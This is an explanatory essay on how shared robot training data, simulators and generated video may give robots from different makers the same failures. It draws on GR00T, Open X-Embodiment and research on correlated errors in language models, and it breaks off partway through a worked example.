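# Shared robot datasets, simulators and synthetic data as sources of correlated blind spots

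## What is a shared blind spot in robots?

A shared blind spot is a weakness that robots from several makers acquire from a shared source of training data. If the source contains hardly any glass cups, for example, robots of different brands may all fail to lift one. Many robots that handle objects now learn their movements from data, whereas older machines followed rules written by engineers. Collecting that data is slow, so companies and laboratories draw on the same sources: public recordings of robots at work (Open X-Embodiment and DROID), NVIDIA's simulators (Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab) and video from NVIDIA's generative models (Cosmos). The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists Ambi Robotics, FieldAI, Flexion, Skild AI and RLWRLD among the partners that use NVIDIA's robotics technology.

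### How engineers train a robot

The program that a robot maker trains is called a *policy*. At each step it takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and usually an instruction in words, and outputs the robot's next movements.

The most direct way to train a policy is imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the images and movements. Each recording is called a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for the recorded images is close to the recorded movements. In a diffusion policy, a common design, the training program adds random noise to the demonstrated movements and the policy learns to predict that noise. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable movement remains. This training measures how closely the policy matches what a person did in the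 recorded scenes, not whether the robot completes the task. It also doesn't specify a correct movement for a scene unlike any of those recorded.

Robots' behaviour does seem to reflect the recordings they were trained on. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, from the GRASP Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, describes over 300 informal trials of π0, a Physical Intelligence policy, fine-tuned for the DROID robot setup. When the researchers typed nonsense as the instruction, the robot picked up marker pens, which may be because they make up 16.67% of the objects in DROID. In another trial, the robot grasped a drawer handle and froze. The lab's explanation is that most training frames with a gripper on a handle show a robot that is not moving. The lab did not run controlled tests of either explanation, but both fit the way imitation works.

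Few laboratories can record enough demonstrations alone. Google DeepMind's *Scaling up learning across many different robot types* describes how 33 academic labs pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot to make Open X-Embodiment. A policy trained on the pooled data had a success rate 50% higher, on average across five robots, than methods developed for each robot separately. Any assessment of the harm from shared gaps in the data should also include this improvement.

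Reinforcement learning trains a policy without demonstrations. The policy tries out movements, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring movements more likely. Formally, the goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) credit simulators that run thousands of robots at once with large advances in walking, drone flight and manipulation. Writing for NVIDIA in *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) describes the approach spreading to finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

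However, the rewards come from the simulator's simplified physics. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, and many reduce the contact between gripper and object to a few points. A policy can earn high rewards by exploiting these simplifications. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, and distinguish it from the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments. The distinction is useful because a simulator can get friction wrong without much harm if the policy tolerates a range of friction.

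Developers usually build a general-purpose policy in stages. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, and then learns to output robot actions. The broad first training is *pretraining*; *fine-tuning* follows, on a smaller dataset for one robot or task. Pretraining can use vastly more data than fine-tuning. For GR00T 2, a model that NVIDIA presented in November 2026, Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports 402,730 hours of video from people wearing head cameras, 10,184 hours with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots. Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of robot data, then raised average success on 50 new tasks from 40% to 95%. NVIDIA had picked those 50 from tasks on which the model passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the figure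 overstates how well the method works in general. Because fine-tuning added only minutes of data to several hundred thousand hours, whatever the robot does with an object absent from the five demonstrations must come almost entirely from pretraining.

Some of the training data may be *synthetic data*, which comes from a simulator or a generative model instead of a real event. A *world model* is a generative model that predicts how a scene will change, usually as video. Given a picture of a kitchen table and an instruction to pick up the cup, it produces a video of a robot doing so. Software can then estimate the movements that match the video, and the result serves as a demonstration, although no robot performed the task. A world model can also be part of the policy. NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on the world model Cosmos, and GR00T 2 predicts the next seconds of video together with the movements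 that would produce them.

### One glass cup, from recording to robot

Suppose a maker trains a kitchen robot on demonstrations that rarely include glass cups. The policy learns from many examples of a gripper closing on a ceramic mug but almost none of one closing on something transparent.

The maker then adds practice in simulation. Many robots carry a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. According to *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025), glass leaves holes in these measurements because refraction, reflection and transmission break the assumptions behind them. A simulator computes depth from the exact geometry of the cup, and *SR3D* (2025), a paper on grasping transparent objects, warns that such depth maps do not capture the errors that transparent materials cause. The policy therefore practises on a glass cup with a complete depth map, but on the real robot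 the cup may be missing from the depth image entirely. Colour images are also affected. *VinT-6D* (2025), a dataset paper on objects held in robot hands, reports that training images from the simulator MuJoCo often differ widely from real ones, particularly for transparent or reflective objects. *SR3D* and *VinT-6D* both add realistic sensor errors to their simulated depth images, and a maker who knows about the defect can do the same.

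*Diffusion Knows Transparency* argues that modern video generators already produce convincing glass, so the cup in a generated video may look right but still move wrongly. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, ran 13 world models on 300 robot tasks and scored the videos with a program trained on human ratings. All 13 did worst on contact and support, the two dimensions that cover errors such as an object rising while the gripper closes on empty space. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, show a generated video in which part of the robot passes into a cup. A policy trained on such videos could learn that closing the gripper somewhere near a cup is enough to lift it.

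Finally, the maker fine-tunes the policy on five demonstrations of stacking plates, and no glass appears in those either. If a second maker uses the same recordings, simulator and generator, its robot starts out with the same defects.

### Blind spots and correlated failures

A *blind spot* is a kind of object, setting, person or physical interaction that a policy fails on because the policy's training inputs lacked or misrepresented it. A robot that drops a glass because its finger pads have worn smooth does not have a blind spot, since its training inputs did not cause the failure. A *shared blind spot* is one that policies from different makers have in common because they were trained on the same input.

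Policies have *correlated failures*, whatever the cause, when they fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. Suppose policies A and B each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% of tasks. If they fail on exactly the same tasks, they fail together on 10%.

A buyer cannot tell which of these holds from the makers' own figures. Each maker would report 90% success either way, and A and B could both fail on anywhere from 0% to 10% of tasks. The buyer also needs to know how often B fails on the tasks that A has failed. If B fails on 10% of them, the failures are independent, and both fail on 1% of all tasks. If B fails on 40% of them, both fail on 4% of all tasks, four times the independent rate.

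A high joint failure rate still does not prove a shared blind spot. Suppose one task in ten involves glass, and each policy fails on 91% of the glass tasks and 1% of the rest, which again comes to 10% overall. Suppose also that the two makers share no training data and that failures are independent within each group of tasks. The two policies then fail together on 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 8.3% of tasks, because glass is hard for both.

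### When the second brand is the backup

Shared blind spots matter when someone buys a second brand of robot in case the first one fails. A hospital kitchen might have 1,000 robot tasks a day and robots from two makers, each with a 10% failure rate. The first robot fails on 100 tasks. If failures are independent, the second completes 90 of those and leaves 10 for the staff. If both robots fail on the same tasks, the second completes none of the 100, so the staff have to do them all and the second brand adds no reliability.

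A second brand of robot still protects against mechanical breakdown, because a dead motor in one machine is unrelated to the other's training data. A shared blind spot affects only the tasks that neither policy can do. A buyer may be slow to recognise it, because two brands stopping at the same shelf suggests a problem with the shelf, whereas a failure by only one brand suggests a problem with the robot.

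A shared blind spot could cause robots across an industry to fail at the same time. If a large supplier switched to clear packaging, warehouse robots from several makers could start dropping parcels in the same week, and a warehouse could not borrow capacity even from a neighbour that uses a different brand.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about shared inputs is that an input has a gap, that the gap causes failures, and that the failures coincide across different makers' robots. Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false.

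Researchers can establish a gap without running a robot. They count the objects in a dataset, compare a simulator's depth images with those of a real camera, or score generated videos for physical errors.

To show that a gap causes failures, researchers have to change the training data and hold the rest of the training fixed. Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5, a later policy than π0, by training versions without particular parts of the data. Without web data, success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74%, while success in familiar conditions fell only from 83% to 82%. Removing one set of data from other robots cut success with unfamiliar objects to 49%, and removing a different set instead cut it to 31%. Each version left out a large block of data, so the experiment does not show what happens when a single kind of object is missing.

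Inspecting the training data can be misleading, as trials with glass show. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to hang cups on a holder, with 200 real demonstrations for each material. Using ordinary colour images, the arm hung the plastic cup in 12 of 20 attempts, the steel cup in 10 and the glass cup in 1. With depth readings added, it never hung the glass cup, which was missing entirely from the depth-based view of the scene. A version that compares paired images from two lenses hung it 3 times. Glass had as many demonstrations as plastic, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference, and sensing is the likelier cause. In GRASP Lab's trials, however, π0 picked up a transparent plastic bottle using colour images alone. It failed every time with a glass teapot it had not trained on, but the teapot also had an unfamiliar shape and the task was pouring,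 so the trial does not show that glass was the cause.

Showing that failures coincide requires comparing policies from different makers on the same tasks, case by case. The comparison should include a policy that never used the common input, since some tasks are hard for everyone. There are reasons to expect the failures to differ. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that even lifting a cup can take a different grasp and different contact when the number of fingers changes, and that a common model still needs work before it runs on a particular robot. A defect in the common model might therefore cause a bad grasp on one maker's robot but not on another's.

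Makers also choose what to train on. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that Open X-Embodiment encourages *shortcut learning* because it has too little variety within its parts and too little overlap between them. A policy that learns a shortcut relies on a cue, such as the camera angle, that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it. According to the same paper, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoid the dataset. They have therefore had little chance to inherit omissions from it.

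## Which training inputs do different robot makers share?

Developers of open research models often train on the same recordings, and many publish a list of what they used. Commercial robots are harder to compare. Many makers use NVIDIA's software, but public statements rarely specify whether a maker used it to train a policy, test one, or do something else.

### The Magic Soup

Developers rarely train on all of Open X-Embodiment, because its parts use different robots, cameras and ways of recording movement. They choose among its *sub-datasets*, most of which were each produced by a single laboratory. *Octo* (2024) describes an early selection that others later copied. To train Octo, an open-source policy, its developers started with about 1.5 million recordings. They removed sub-datasets that had no camera images, did not express movements as changes in the position of the robot's hand,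 or seemed too repetitive, blurry or niche. That left 25 sub-datasets with 800,000 recordings. The developers roughly sorted the sub-datasets into "more diverse" and "less diverse" and doubled the weight of the more diverse ones, so that training drew on them more often.

On one type of robot arm, a small version of Octo scored an average of 83% over 40 trials when trained on all 25 sub-datasets, compared with 60% when trained on an earlier selection of 11 and 43% when trained only on data from that arm, also averaged over 40 trials each. A developer who avoids shared data to avoid shared gaps may therefore end up with a worse robot.

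Open X-Embodiment had grown to more than 70 sub-datasets and 2 million recordings by the time of *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes another open-source policy. OpenVLA's developers kept only sub-datasets that showed single-arm control and had at least one camera viewing the scene from outside the robot. They weighted these sub-datasets as Octo's developers had and trained on 970,000 recordings in total. Octo and OpenVLA therefore share many recordings and the Octo team's rough judgement of which recordings are diverse. If that team gave too little weight to a useful kind of scene, both policies had little training on it.

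OpenVLA's developers also tried adding DROID, with a weight of 10%. The policy's predictions of the movements in DROID stayed inaccurate, so they dropped the dataset for the last third of training. A policy described as "trained on DROID" may therefore have learned the data poorly and then trained for a long time without it.

Robotics researchers call one such selection the "Magic Soup". *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* analyses a version named Magic Soup++, which contains 27 sub-datasets chosen for their quality, and lists π0 among the several models that used it. Developers still use Open X-Embodiment. OpenEAI-VLA, a policy described in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), was pretrained only on that data. A project can also inherit what a model learned from the mixture, without downloading the data, by building on that model. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*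 (2025), numerous later projects started from OpenVLA, which had been trained this way.

The main evidence against different makers using the same training data is the claim in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoid Open X-Embodiment. That claim comes from outside the two companies, and "largely" allows for some use. Physical Intelligence's own experiment found that π0.5 did much worse without data from other robots, but this doesn't settle the matter because the experiment did not remove Open X-Embodiment by itself. A company's policy can also be trained on public data after pretraining. The π0 that GRASP Lab tested had been fine-tuned for the DROID setup, which may explain its apparent bias toward marker pens.

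### From robot recordings to human video

*GR00T N1* (2025) breaks down the 8,376 hours of pretraining data for NVIDIA's first GR00T policy, which controls humanoid robots, by source. About 68% of the hours came from public datasets that any other maker could use. AgiBot-Alpha, a public dataset recorded on 100 robots, supplied 1,979 hours. Seven sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, the largest of which was DROID, supplied 1,159 hours, or 14%. Another 2,517 hours were first-person video of people doing tasks such as cooking and assembly, and 85% of that came from one public collection, Ego4D. NVIDIA recorded only 88 hours by steering its own humanoids.

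Most of the remaining hours were synthetic, with 1,743 from simulation and 827 from a video generator. NVIDIA built the generator by fine-tuning a video model on its 88 hours of recordings, then prompted it to show different tasks starting from the same opening images. This added variety in tasks, but the robot and the rooms came from the original recordings.

Hours are only a rough guide to a dataset's influence, since a training program can sample a small dataset more often than a large one. Still, measured by hours, a company with its own robots and simulator took most of its data from elsewhere.

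For GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA added generated demonstrations of 12 new kinds of action to the pretraining data. It also fine-tuned one version on human videos that included unfamiliar objects, and success with such objects rose from 15% to 55%. The next large change was the amount of human video. In *Develop Humanoid Robot Policies End-to-End with NVIDIA Isaac GR00T*, NVIDIA lists about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video for GR00T N1.7, plus about 8,000 hours from simulation. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7*, an article by NVIDIA (2026), puts the human video at 20,854 hours and reports that increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average task completion rate.

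Human video reached 92% of the hours of training data with GR00T 2. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test on 72 tasks in which NVIDIA raised the share of human video from 0% to 100%. Success rose from 64% to 77% in a video simulation and from 50% to 70% on a real robot.

Open X-Embodiment can make up only a small part of GR00T 2's training data. The article names the robots in that data, including the Franka arm that DROID uses, but not the datasets. If NVIDIA included all 1,159 hours of Open X-Embodiment data that it used for GR00T N1, they would make up 5% of the remotely steered robot data and less than 0.3% of the total. Gaps in Open X-Embodiment are therefore likely to matter much less for GR00T 2 than for OpenVLA, unless NVIDIA weighted those hours very heavily.

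Other developers also train on human video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) presents HumanWAM-Vanilla, pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video and no robot data. In *Ropedia W0*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video, drawn from 14 public datasets of people, 13 of robots, and their own recordings.

Robot makers that switch to human video can still end up sharing data. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of GR00T 2's human video, and Infobae reports that the licence allows commercial use. Two competitors could both stop using Open X-Embodiment and still train on video of the same people doing the same jobs.

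The table shows the training inputs that each model's developers, or researchers writing about the model, have reported. A dash means that the works named above do not mention that input for the model, though the developers may still have used it.

| Model | Open X-Embodiment, including DROID | Simulation or generated video | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo (2024) | 25 sub-datasets, 800,000 recordings | — | — |
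| OpenVLA (2024) | 970,000 recordings, with Octo's weights; DROID for two-thirds of training | — | Images and text |
| π0 (2024) | Magic Soup++, 27 sub-datasets | — | — |
| π0.5 (2025) | Largely avoided, according to outside researchers | — | Web data; recordings from other robots |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Largely avoided, according to outside researchers | — | — |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 7 sub-datasets, 1,159 hours | 1,743 hours simulated; 827 hours generated | AgiBot-Alpha, 1,979 hours; human video, 2,517 hours |
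| GR00T N1.5 (2025) | — | Generated demonstrations of 12 new actions | Human video, in fine-tuning of one version |
| GR00T 1.7 (2026) | — | About 8,000 hours simulated | About 32,000 hours of robot and human recordings |
| GR00T 2 (2026) | — | Built on Cosmos | Human video, 402,730 hours; hand-held grippers, 10,184; steered robots, 23,500 |
| OpenEAI-VLA (2026) | Only data source in pretraining | — | Images and text in fine-tuning |
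| HumanWAM-Vanilla (2026) | None in pretraining | — | Human video, 50,000 hours |
| Ropedia W0 (2026), a world model | — | — | 27 public datasets; in-house recordings |

### Who uses Isaac and Cosmos, and for what

For commercial robots, the best public evidence is often a supplier's list of customers. In a March 2026 press release, NVIDIA (2026) named dozens of companies that use its robotics products, and Docca named more in November. The next table sorts them by what NVIDIA said they were doing, so some companies appear more than once.

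| Use that NVIDIA described | Named in March 2026 | Named in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data with Cosmos | FieldAI, Skild AI; Generalist AI ("to explore") | — |
| Training in simulation | CMR Surgical, Johnson & Johnson MedTech, Disney, Samsung | MicroAGI |
| Testing or validating in simulation | FieldAI, Skild AI, World Labs, FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA, KUKA | — |
| Adopting or trying a GR00T model | AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics, Noble Machines | Foxconn (applying), Siemens (evaluating), Nexuni (testing) |
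| Developing robots, with no clear statement about training | 1X, AGIBOT, Agility, Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics, Figure, Hexagon Robotics, Humanoid, Mentee, NEURA Robotics | Ambi Robotics, Bosch Research, Dexmate, Dyna Robotics, FieldAI, Flexion, Noitom Robotics, RLWRLD, Siemens, Skild AI, Walden Robotics |

The rows have very different implications for blind spots. Errors in simulated or generated data used to train a policy can shape how the robot moves. A simulator used only for testing may fail to reveal a fault, but it did not cause it.

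FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA and KUKA are adding NVIDIA's simulation software to their tools for planning and checking production lines. The press release announcing this also puts the four companies' installed robots worldwide at more than 2 million. Nothing in the release suggests that those robots learned their movements in Isaac Sim, so it would be wrong to count them as sharing a training input.

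The release's opening phrase, "Building on NVIDIA technology", covers even more. Medtronic is on that list, but the only detail given is that it is exploring IGX Thor, a computer for running software in surgical robots. Two robots can use the same type of computer without sharing training data.

The ten humanoid makers in the bottom row are the hardest to classify. According to NVIDIA, they use Cosmos, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to speed up the "development and validation" of their robots. Some may well train policies this way, since Isaac Lab is designed for that. The wording would also fit a company that trains on its own recordings and checks the results in Isaac Sim.

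NVIDIA's guide to the GR00T platform has a similar list of companies "integrating components" of it, including 1X, Agility, ANYbotics and Skild AI. One component, Isaac ROS, helps run a finished policy on a robot and contributes no training data. Another, Isaac Teleop, records demonstrations. In the guide's example, a person steers a simulated humanoid while a software controller calculates the targets for its joints, and the policy learns to output those targets. NVIDIA warns that a different controller would produce different training data for the same motion. Two makers that use the same controller could therefore train its patterns into their policies, even if each records its own private demonstrations.

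Robots from different makers may share an entire policy as well as training inputs. In the March release, NVIDIA reports that Skild AI is working with both ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to run its general-purpose policy on their machines. A factory that bought an arm from each maker as a precaution could end up running the same policy on both. The two arms would then share everything the policy learned in training, including what it learned from data that only Skild AI has.

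### Inputs made from other inputs

The recordings, simulators and generated video depend on one another, because developers use each to build the others.

NVIDIA's world model Cosmos 3 is the clearest case. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA further trained one version of the model on DROID to produce a policy for controlling a robot. NVIDIA also trained the Cosmos 3 generator on simulated scenes and has published five sets of them, covering physical interactions, robots, warehouses, driving and digital humans. A maker that generates video with Cosmos 3 instead of using a simulator therefore still relies indirectly on simulator output.

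A robot policy can depend on shared inputs at more than one stage of training. MicroAGI, a company that trains robots to swap Ethernet cables, starts from GR00T 2 and trains it further by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab. If the Cosmos model inside GR00T 2 also learned from simulated scenes, MicroAGI's policy has been trained on simulated physics twice, and a simplification common to both simulators could be reinforced. Experiments would be needed to show whether such an error survives each step.

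Products from different companies also overlap. *GR00T N1* cites Cosmos among the video models that NVIDIA fine-tuned to make training data, but gives details only for Wan2.1, an Alibaba model, so even NVIDIA's own policies may not have learned from Cosmos video. Cosmos and Wan are also not necessarily independent of each other. Cosmos 3 compresses the video it generates with an encoder from a later Wan model, Wan2.2, and NVIDIA left that encoder unchanged during training. If the encoder blurs a fine detail, Cosmos 3 and Wan2.2 will both have trouble reproducing it.

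The models that interpret images and instructions overlap too. OpenEAI-VLA uses Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and GR00T 1.7 uses NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, which has the Qwen3-VL architecture.

These links make it harder to find a comparison policy that never used the suspect input. A researcher who suspects DROID, for instance, could not use the DROID version of Cosmos 3 as the comparison, even though its name suggests it came from NVIDIA's simulation work. The researcher would have to trace the history of each part of the comparison policy, and nobody outside the company can do that for most commercial robots.

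### NVIDIA as a common supplier

NVIDIA supplies the simulator, the Cosmos world model and the GR00T policies, and it also gives away data. Members of the Cosmos Coalition, including Generalist, Agile Robots and Skild AI, train on NVIDIA's computers and contribute models and data in return, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. One robot maker's data could therefore reach a competitor through a later version of Cosmos. That would spread any omissions in the data, though it could also fill gaps in what the competitor had collected.

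According to The Robot Report, NVIDIA also plans to invest in RLWRLD, a South Korean company on NVIDIA's November list of partners.

Much of this material reaches developers through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. NVIDIA distributes Cosmos 3's simulated scenes and GR00T 2's open video there. It has also added GR00T 1.7 and some of its datasets to LeRobot, Hugging Face's software for robot learning, and plans to add Cosmos 3. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The purchase would give NVIDIA a main distribution point for robot data, in addition to the simulator and the world model it already owns.

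The purchase would most plausibly affect what developers use first. A small company with no data of its own will tend to start with whatever is free, well documented and compatible with its software, and NVIDIA would influence all three. The purchase creates no blind spots by itself, because a new owner doesn't change what is in a dataset. A common supplier can also fix a fault for many makers at once. If NVIDIA corrected how Isaac Lab models a slippery surface, every maker that retrained its policy with the new version would benefit.

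### What companies do not disclose

The most open developers publish enough for outsiders to estimate an input's influence. Octo and OpenVLA were released with the weight of each sub-dataset, and GR00T N1 with the number of hours from each source. Less has been published about the training data for later GR00T models. If the 32,000 hours of training data for GR00T 1.7 include its 20,854 hours of human video, about 11,000 hours remain, and neither of NVIDIA's two articles names the datasets they came from. For GR00T 2, iXBT and Infobae give the total for each type of recording but don't name the collections included.

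Customer lists don't show how much each company used a tool. A company that generated one hour of Cosmos video as an experiment could appear on the same list as one that generated 10,000 hours for its main product. The name of a tool also doesn't fully identify the training input. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers choose between two physics engines, PhysX and Newton, so two makers that both "train in Isaac Lab" may have used different models of contact and friction.

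Information is scarcest on the last steps before a robot goes on sale. A buyer would need to know which demonstrations the maker used for fine-tuning, which earlier data it dropped, and whether it kept training the policy after delivery. NVIDIA's releases cover none of this for the makers they name, and a maker may have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

Outsiders who cannot examine a model's training data can still test its behaviour if they can get the model. NVIDIA has promised to release the weights of GR00T 2, the numbers that training produced, in December 2026. Researchers could then run GR00T 2 alongside an unrelated policy and look for objects on which both fail. To test policies that makers do not release, they would have to buy the robots.

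## Do AI models trained on the same data err together?

Outside robotics, researchers have found that models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases, though not in every experiment. Researchers testing this on robots have to separate the effect of shared data from the difficulty of the tasks, which can also make models fail together.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

Companies that screen job applicants with similar software may make the same mistake about the same applicant, much as a backup robot may repeat the first robot's mistake. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the *component-sharing hypothesis*: if systems share components, such as training data or a pretrained model, they will fail the same people more often.

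To measure this, they compare how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

H is 1 when failures fall on the same people as often as independence predicts, and higher when they do so more often. H is 4 for the earlier pair of robot policies, which fail together four times as often as independence predicts.

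To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of simple classifiers on records of people, including German credit contracts and US census responses. Each classifier in a group predicted something different about the same person, such as whether the person had a job or had health insurance. The classifiers in a group either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own random sample of the same source. H was generally higher when the classifiers shared records, but error rates were nearly identical in the two arrangements, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

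In some cases, contrary to the pattern, the two arrangements gave similar results or separate records gave the higher H. Few people are failed by every classifier, so small changes in training can change the count a lot. The gap also closed as the training sets grew, because two large random samples from the same source are very similar.

That limits what the experiment can show about blind spots. If the laboratories behind a robot dataset seldom recorded glass cups, two random halves of the dataset will both contain few recordings of them. Policies trained on the two halves would then have the same gap in their training data, even though they shared no recordings.

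In the census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, for which it stayed close to 1. Similarly, a robot test that compared only success rates for "kitchens" and "bedrooms" could miss that two policies fail on the same few objects.

### Why shared pretrained models gave mixed results

Bommasani and colleagues also tested *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They expected more overlap when adaptation left more of the foundation model unchanged. *Linear probing* freezes the model and trains only a simple classifier on its output, while fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model.

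The first experiment used photographs of celebrities, with one classifier detecting earrings and another detecting necklaces. As expected, classifiers built by probing CLIP, a foundation model for images, had a higher H than those built by fine-tuning it. But classifiers trained from scratch had the highest H. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the classifiers built on it from doing the same.

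A second experiment used text and compared failure rates for groups, because its four datasets had no individual cases in common. Probing again gave the highest H. Fine-tuning gave about the same H as a method that leaves 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of overlap in failures.

For robots, these results suggest that two makers who fine-tune the same pretrained policy may end up with different failures. They also suggest that starting from a broad common model could leave the makers with fewer shared blind spots than if both trained from scratch on the same narrow dataset.

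Models can also learn different things from the same data. For *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of image classifier on the same small dataset. Two convolutional networks, which are specialised for images, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of model. The researchers did not train comparison models on separate data, so the experiment cannot show how much of any correlation came from the shared data.

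### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The models agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers, and every pair agreed more often than the random rate. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

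Kim and colleagues then estimated which features were associated with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, the estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

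The analysis did not measure shared training data directly, and developer and architecture are rough substitutes for it. Error patterns may reveal links that companies have not disclosed. The models text-unicorn (Google) and palmyra-x-v3 (Writer) gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A similar comparison might identify robots that run versions of the same policy.

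How often two models fail on the same question is separate from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. Two models could agree whenever both are wrong but rarely both be wrong. Someone buying a backup robot first needs to know how often both robots fail at the same task. Whether they fail in the same way is useful mainly as a clue to the cause.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues resembles the buyer's problem more closely. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have received no interview. When the firms used a range of language models to rank them, about 20% received none. But some of those applicants may have been poor fits whom independent recruiters would also have rejected.

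*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause but does not test this. An event that surprised nearly everyone would also push all three models' errors in the same direction, whatever they had trained on.

### Hard tasks make unrelated systems fail together

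Engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades ago, when they hoped to make software safer by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why the programs would usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Their argument applies directly to robots. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly drawn policy fails on task x. If two policies are drawn independently, the chance that both fail on that task is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all tasks gives

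P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over tasks and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between tasks. The first term, (E[θ])², is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is zero only if every task is equally hard.

Suppose half the tasks have θ = 0.1 and half have θ = 0.5. The average failure rate is 0.3, so if failures were independent, both policies would fail on 0.3² = 9% of tasks. They actually both fail on 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 13%. H is therefore 1.44, even though the policies share no data.

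The difference can be large even when each program is reliable. In one hypothetical example, Eckhardt and Lee gave each program an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs. If some inputs were harder than others, to a realistic degree, it would take 17 programs to reach that level.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program without discussing the work with each other. Every version succeeded on more than 99% of a million tests, but joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. On some tests, eight versions failed at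 once. However, the students all worked from the same specification and the same 15 sets of example data.

Difficulty also complicates the findings on language models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They gave each answer option its own difficulty, so that many models could choose the same tempting wrong answer without any link between them. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it turned slightly negative.

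However, adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real common cause of errors. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, so a blind spot shared by all the models makes the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, and it returned as they added models from other developers. Similarly, robotics researchers who use only DROID-trained policies to judge how difficult glass cups are could mistake a gap in DROID for a property of glass.

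### What shared data adds

To add a shared dataset to the example above, suppose the harder half of the tasks involve glass, and half of all available datasets contain enough glass. Policies trained on those datasets fail on 10% of glass tasks, and policies trained on the others fail on 90%. A randomly drawn policy still fails on 50% of glass tasks on average.

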